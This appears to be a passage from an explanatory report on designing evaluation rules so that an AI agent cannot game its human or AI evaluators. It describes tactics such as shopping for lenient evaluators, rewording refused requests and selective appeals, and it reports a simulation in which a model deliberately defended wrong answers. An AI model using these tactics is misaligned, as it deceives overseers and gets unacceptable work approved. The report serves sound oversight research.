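The same-evaluator rule, like the reassignment of the refiled Alabama case, stops an agent from looking for a more lenient evaluator but not from exploiting one person's good and bad days. An operator can prevent this too by storing the first answer and returning it whenever the question comes back, which also saves evaluators' time. Both rules remove most of the value of a second chance. If an evaluator refused good work because of a settled misunderstanding, asking the same person again won't help. The operator also needs substitutes for evaluators who fall ill or leave,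 and should draw them in advance so that an agent can't gain by waiting for an absence.

If the operator fixes the number of answers beforehand, records it and counts every answer, an agent can't discard answers it dislikes or stop when the average suits it. With a majority of three, it is safe to stop once two evaluators agree, because the third can't change the verdict, so the majority rule in the table needs fewer than three evaluators on average. The recorded number also lets a learner correct a score that someone selected. However, fixing the number uses more evaluators than easy questions need, and counting every answer keeps careless ones in the average. An agent can also still choose when to ask its question or disguise a repeated question as a new one.

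Appeals open to both sides cancel out if both use them equally, but an agent may have no opponent. The operator could take that role by sending some approvals to a second evaluator. Matching the agent's appeal rate is not enough if the agent can pick the refusals it is likely to overturn. Suppose any evaluator would approve each piece in one half of the agent's work with probability 0.6 and would never approve anything in the other half, and the agent knows which half is which. It appeals only refusals from the first half, which are two-sevenths of all its refusals. If the operator reviews a random two-sevenths of approvals, the overall approval rate still rises from 30% to 38.6%. The operator must review every approval to bring the rate back to 30%.

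Hiding the rota and the evaluators' identities makes it harder for an agent to wait for a lenient evaluator. If an agent can choose among ten shifts, reducing the correlation between its forecast and its score from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces its gain from 0.77 standard deviations to 0.15. Secrecy does not prevent blind retries, because an agent can keep the best of ten scores without knowing who gave them. Secrecy also makes it harder for anyone affected to object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest. The operator can avoid much of this problem by drawing the evaluator only after the agent submits its question, then publishing the evaluator's name with the answer. Under this rule, waiting gains the agent nothing unless the whole pool is predictably more generous at certain times.

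An agent may also gain by not asking, like the child who expects both parents to say "doctor". A mandatory question removes that option but takes up evaluators' time even when the answer is obvious. Where asking every time is impractical, the agent can act on an estimate of what the evaluator would have said, as in counterfactual learning. That estimate must use everything the agent knows. Suppose evaluators approve 30% of requests, and the operator allows a random 30% of the actions the agent doesn't ask about. An agent that expects a 10% chance of approval then does better by not asking. Refusing every action the agent doesn't ask about removes this gain, and it works well for permissions. It doesn't work for a question such as which of two answers people prefer, where neither option is a refusal.

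### What counts as the same question

A limit on repeated questions needs a definition of "the same question", because otherwise an agent can get a new evaluator by rewording its request. Suppose an evaluator refuses a request to delete last year's log files. The agent then asks to free disk space by removing files more than a year old. If the system compares only the text, it treats this as a new question and draws a new evaluator. Storing the first answer doesn't prevent this, because the answer is stored under the old wording.

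For permissions, the operator can define a question by the action it would authorise, such as deleting particular files. An agent could still split the action into smaller requests, so the system also has to track their combined effect. Questions about preferences are harder to define because no single action identifies them. A language model could judge whether two questions mean the same thing, but an agent with many attempts could search for a wording that the model wrongly treats as new.

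An agent that corrects a refused report deserves a new evaluation, but a broad definition of "the same report" can deny it one and so remove its reason to fix mistakes. Yet if any change makes a report new, the agent can get another random draw of evaluator by altering a comma. A reasonable compromise is to count attempts per task. The agent may revise and resubmit its work, but each submission counts as another attempt and faces a stricter test.

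### A threshold that rises with each attempt

To set such a test, the operator chooses a maximum probability that unacceptable work passes on at least one attempt, then divides it among the attempts. If the maximum is 5%, the first attempt could be allowed a 2.5% chance of passing, the second 1.25%, and each later attempt half the chance of the one before. The probability that any attempt succeeds is at most the sum of these chances, which stays below 5% however many attempts the agent makes, even if the attempts are correlated.

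If scores for unacceptable work follow a normal distribution, the thresholds for the first three attempts are 1.96, 2.24 and 2.50 standard deviations above its mean. A fixed threshold of 1.64 would pass unacceptable work 5% of the time on one attempt, but 40% of the time at least once in ten independent attempts.

Good work is more likely to fail its first attempt under a rising threshold than under a fixed one. If its scores average three standard deviations above those of unacceptable work, it passes the fixed threshold 91% of the time and the first rising threshold 85% of the time. With three attempts under the rising thresholds, it passes 99% of the time, while unacceptable work passes at most 4.4% of the time. The operator must know how unacceptable work usually scores and count the attempts correctly.

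### Accumulating evidence over repeated answers

A rising threshold counts a narrow failure on an earlier attempt the same as a terrible one, but a running total can use every answer. As Cho and Sun explain in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026), such a total must be an e-process, a number that starts at 1 and, for unacceptable work, is never expected to rise at the next step, whatever has happened before. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the total for unacceptable work ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If the operator accepts work only when the total reaches 20, unacceptable work has at most a 5% chance of ever passing, even if the agent decides when to stop.

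In the example with approval rates of 0.8 for good work and 0.1 for bad work, each approval multiplies the total by 0.8/0.1 = 8, and each refusal multiplies it by 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22. For bad work, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × (0.2/0.9) = 1, as required. Work is accepted after two approvals if there have been no refusals, and after three if there have been one or two. If the agent may consult up to seven evaluators, this rule accepts 97.7% of good work and 1.7% of bad work, and good work needs about three evaluators on average. A majority vote of seven would accept 96.7% of good work and 0.3% of bad work, but would always need at least four evaluators to reach a verdict.

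The 5% limit covers only work that each evaluator has at most a 10% chance of approving, whatever the earlier answers were. Work that each evaluator approves half the time passes 60% of the time under the seven-evaluator rule. The rule therefore limits how far an agent can benefit from bad work but does not make its other results unbiased.

For numerical scores, Cho and Sun compare each new score with a pool of high scores that an evaluator gave to work known to be wrong. If the pool has n scores and k of them are at least as high as the new one, they calculate p = (k + 1)/(n + 1). The operator then converts p into a multiplier whose average is at most 1 for unacceptable work, for example 1/(2√p). A score with p = 0.04 multiplies the total by 2.5, so four such scores raise it to 39, although none would be convincing alone.

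This conversion assumes that unacceptable work scores high no more often in use than in the pool. That assumption is likely to fail if an agent gets better at impressing the evaluator. Cho and Sun calculate how errors in it accumulate. If the distribution of p is off by at most 2 percentage points at each step and no multiplier exceeds 5, the 5% limit can rise to 13% over ten steps.

They tested the rule on programming tasks, where a language model wrote ten successive programs for each task. The rule saw results from only some of the tests, and they used the others to judge whether the programs were correct. The rule stopped too early and released a wrong program less often than the stopping rules they compared it with, but it still released programs for many tasks that the model eventually solved.

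*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method that controls the opposite error, limiting how often a monitor wrongly stops an agent that would have succeeded. In tests on six datasets with three agents, it controlled these false alarms better than the alternatives. It needs a few hundred past runs with known outcomes. A monitor with few false alarms can still miss many failures, so an operator worried about wrongful approvals has to reverse the method to limit how often the monitor approves an agent that would fail.

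### Accepting a claim after repeated checks

When an agent makes a factual claim, a reviewer can ask for details and check them instead of judging the whole argument. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give a rule that limits the chance of accepting a false claim to a chosen level δ, however the agent adapts its answers. It works as follows:

1. The evidence M starts at 1, and the reviewer always asks at least one question.
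2. Before each check, the reviewer sets q, an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes if the reviewer makes no mistake. The reviewer also needs a lower limit c on the chance of carrying out the check correctly.
3. The chance that a false claim passes the check in practice is then at most Q = 1 − c(1 − q). If the claim passes, M is divided by Q. If it fails, the reviewer rejects it immediately.
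4. The reviewer accepts once M reaches 1/δ, and rejects the claim if the permitted number of rounds runs out first.

For a false claim, the evidence after a check is M/Q with probability at most Q, and zero otherwise, so its expected value is at most M. This makes the evidence an e-process, and Ville's inequality gives the limit δ. The checks need not be independent, but q and c must hold after every possible conversation, including one designed to confuse the reviewer. The reviewer may follow up on suspicious answers as long as a random check remains likely enough in each round to justify q.

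The number of checks needed depends on how much each one reveals. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc consider a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as no speaker being in two places at once. If only one requirement fails, checking a random one finds the problem 1% of the time. If the organiser carries out checks correctly 90% of the time and δ is 5%, the schedule must pass more than 300 checks to be accepted.

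Some claims allow much stronger checks. A simple random test of a matrix multiplication catches any wrong result at least half the time. Under assumed rates of human error, five such tests accept a wrong result at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91.1% of the time. A reviewer who uses the same total effort to multiply the matrices in full accepts a wrong result at most 6.2% of the time and a correct one at least 93.8% of the time. Adding checks reduces wrongful acceptances but makes it more likely that a true claim will be rejected.

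The guarantee covers one fixed claim. A revised claim starts a new review, so if δ is 5%, an agent that submits ten false claims may have up to a 50% chance of getting at least one accepted. The claim must also be definitely true or false, and Zhang, Foster and Sedoc explicitly exclude questions about preferences. The rule can help verify whether an agent deleted only the files it was allowed to delete, but not whether people wanted them deleted.

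Their simulations used AI models as reviewers but did not apply the acceptance rule. When one model deliberately defended wrong answers to difficult science questions, a smaller model accepted 6.1% of those answers, or 9.1% when the first model knew its reviewer was smaller. On a harder set of questions, with no deliberate deception, the smaller model accepted 32.1% of wrong first answers and only 25.0% of right ones, so questioning an agent without reliable checks can be useless.

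### Requiring several checks to agree

Another approach is to let an agent try again until several checks all approve. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, calculate the error and cost when each attempt produces new work. Let ε be the share of attempts that are wrong, A the chance that a check approves wrong work, and R the chance that it rejects right work. If t independent checks must all approve, then

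odds that accepted work is wrong = ε/(1 − ε) × (A/(1 − R))^t

An attempt passes all t checks with probability s = (1 − ε)(1 − R)^t + ε × A^t. On average, the process therefore needs 1/s attempts, and t/s checks if it runs all t on every attempt. More checks reduce the error only if a check is more likely to approve right work than wrong work.

The table below uses the same approval rates as before and assumes that half of all attempts are wrong. The last column keeps the average approval rate for wrong work at 10% but assumes that a tenth of wrong work passes every check and the rest passes none.

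| Checks that must agree | Average attempts | Average number of checks | Accepted work that is wrong | The same, if checks share a weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 2 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 1.5% | 13.5% |
| 3 | 3.9 | 11.7 | 0.2% | 16.3% |

Each additional independent check divides the odds of error by eight. If the checks share a weakness, adding more makes the result worse, because they reject more good work without catching the deceptive cases. Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that the error need not fall steadily with more checks when some wrong work is harder to detect.

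Real AI judges often share weaknesses. When all nine judges that Kohli tested agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for independent judges of similar accuracy. Adding more versions of the same models helps little. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses AI judges to check product data, found that 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so an operator gains more from adding a new family than from adding a new prompt.

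The formula also doesn't apply if an agent resubmits the same bad work. Three independent checks would all approve it once in a thousand attempts, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually pass. Limiting the number of attempts solves this only if the process then rejects the work. In the one-check example, a process that stops after three attempts and keeps the last candidate anyway ends up with wrong work 23% of the time.

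Zhao and colleagues tested a related rule with GPT-6 Astra on 16-step calculations. A program checked the result after every four steps, and if the check failed, the calculation returned to the last verified result. The average number of model calls matched their prediction of 25.2, and one calculation in a hundred failed. Because the program could verify each result exactly, the test does not show how well the rule works with fallible judges.

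### Correcting a score after a search

Even after an agent has searched for the highest score, an operator can estimate how good the result is by using one set of data to choose and another to measure. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for researchers who try many prompts on a benchmark. Its method, SIREN, first freezes the list of candidate prompts. It then repeatedly splits a separate set of questions in two, uses one half to weight the candidates and the other to score them, and averages the results. The proof requires the weights to change smoothly with the scores, so SIREN does not just pick the highest-scoring candidate.

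The tests of SIREN covered mathematics and law questions, eleven language models, two prompt-search methods, and four search budgets. The usual method, which chooses and scores the best prompt on the same questions, gave averages 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above the reference value, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's averages were within 0.2 points of the reference value. SIREN correctly indicated whether the search had improved on the default prompt in 167 of the 176 comparisons, compared with 109 for the usual method.

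This comparison favours SIREN because the reference value uses the same weighting as SIREN. With the settings in the main tests, a prompt that scores ten points higher than another gets only about 11% more weight, so SIREN reports a score close to the average of all the candidates. Part of the winner's higher score is therefore real. For mathematics with random search, the best prompt averaged 2.3 points above the reference when it was chosen on half the questions and scored on the rest, compared with 3.1 when the same questions were used for both. Reusing the questions probably accounts for less than one of those 3.1 points.

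An operator could apply the same idea to evaluators by having some choose among an agent's reports and others score the chosen one. If all the answers concern the same report, there is nothing to choose, and the operator can average them. Neither method works if the agent has hidden some of the answers.

### How far the evidence goes

| Rule | What it prevents | What remains possible | Main cost | Evidence |
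|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same evaluator | Retrying with someone more lenient | Exploiting good days, persuasion | First evaluator's mistakes remain | Calculation, one court case |
| Fixed number of answers, all counted | Retrying and discarding | Choosing when to ask, rewording | More evaluators | Proof |
| Appeals by both sides | One-sided appeals | Appealing selectively | Second rulings | Calculation |
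| Hidden rota and identities | Waiting for a known evaluator | Blind retries | Conflicts of interest are harder to spot | Calculation |
| Mandatory question, neutral default | Avoiding the question | Retries after an answer | Evaluators' time, estimating the default | Proof, small simulation of the default |
| Rising threshold | Unlimited chances for bad work | Rewording to reset the count | Harder first attempt | Proof |
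| Accumulated evidence | Stopping at a lucky score | Learning to impress the evaluator | Examples of known failures | Proof, coding test |
| Sequential acceptance | Adapting answers to pass a false claim | Submitting revised claims | Many checks, some true claims rejected | Proof |
| Several checks must agree | Passing on one lucky approval | Exploiting shared weaknesses | More attempts and checks | Proof, test of a related rule |
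| SIREN | Inflated scores from reused questions | Hiding results | Separate data for scoring | Proof, benchmark tests |

Accumulated evidence and SIREN were tested on systems that were trying to do a task well and had no incentive to defeat the rule. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc simulated deliberate deception, which is closer to what an operator should worry about, but they did not use their acceptance rule in those simulations. The rules about who answers and how often also have not been tested against an agent trained to get around them.
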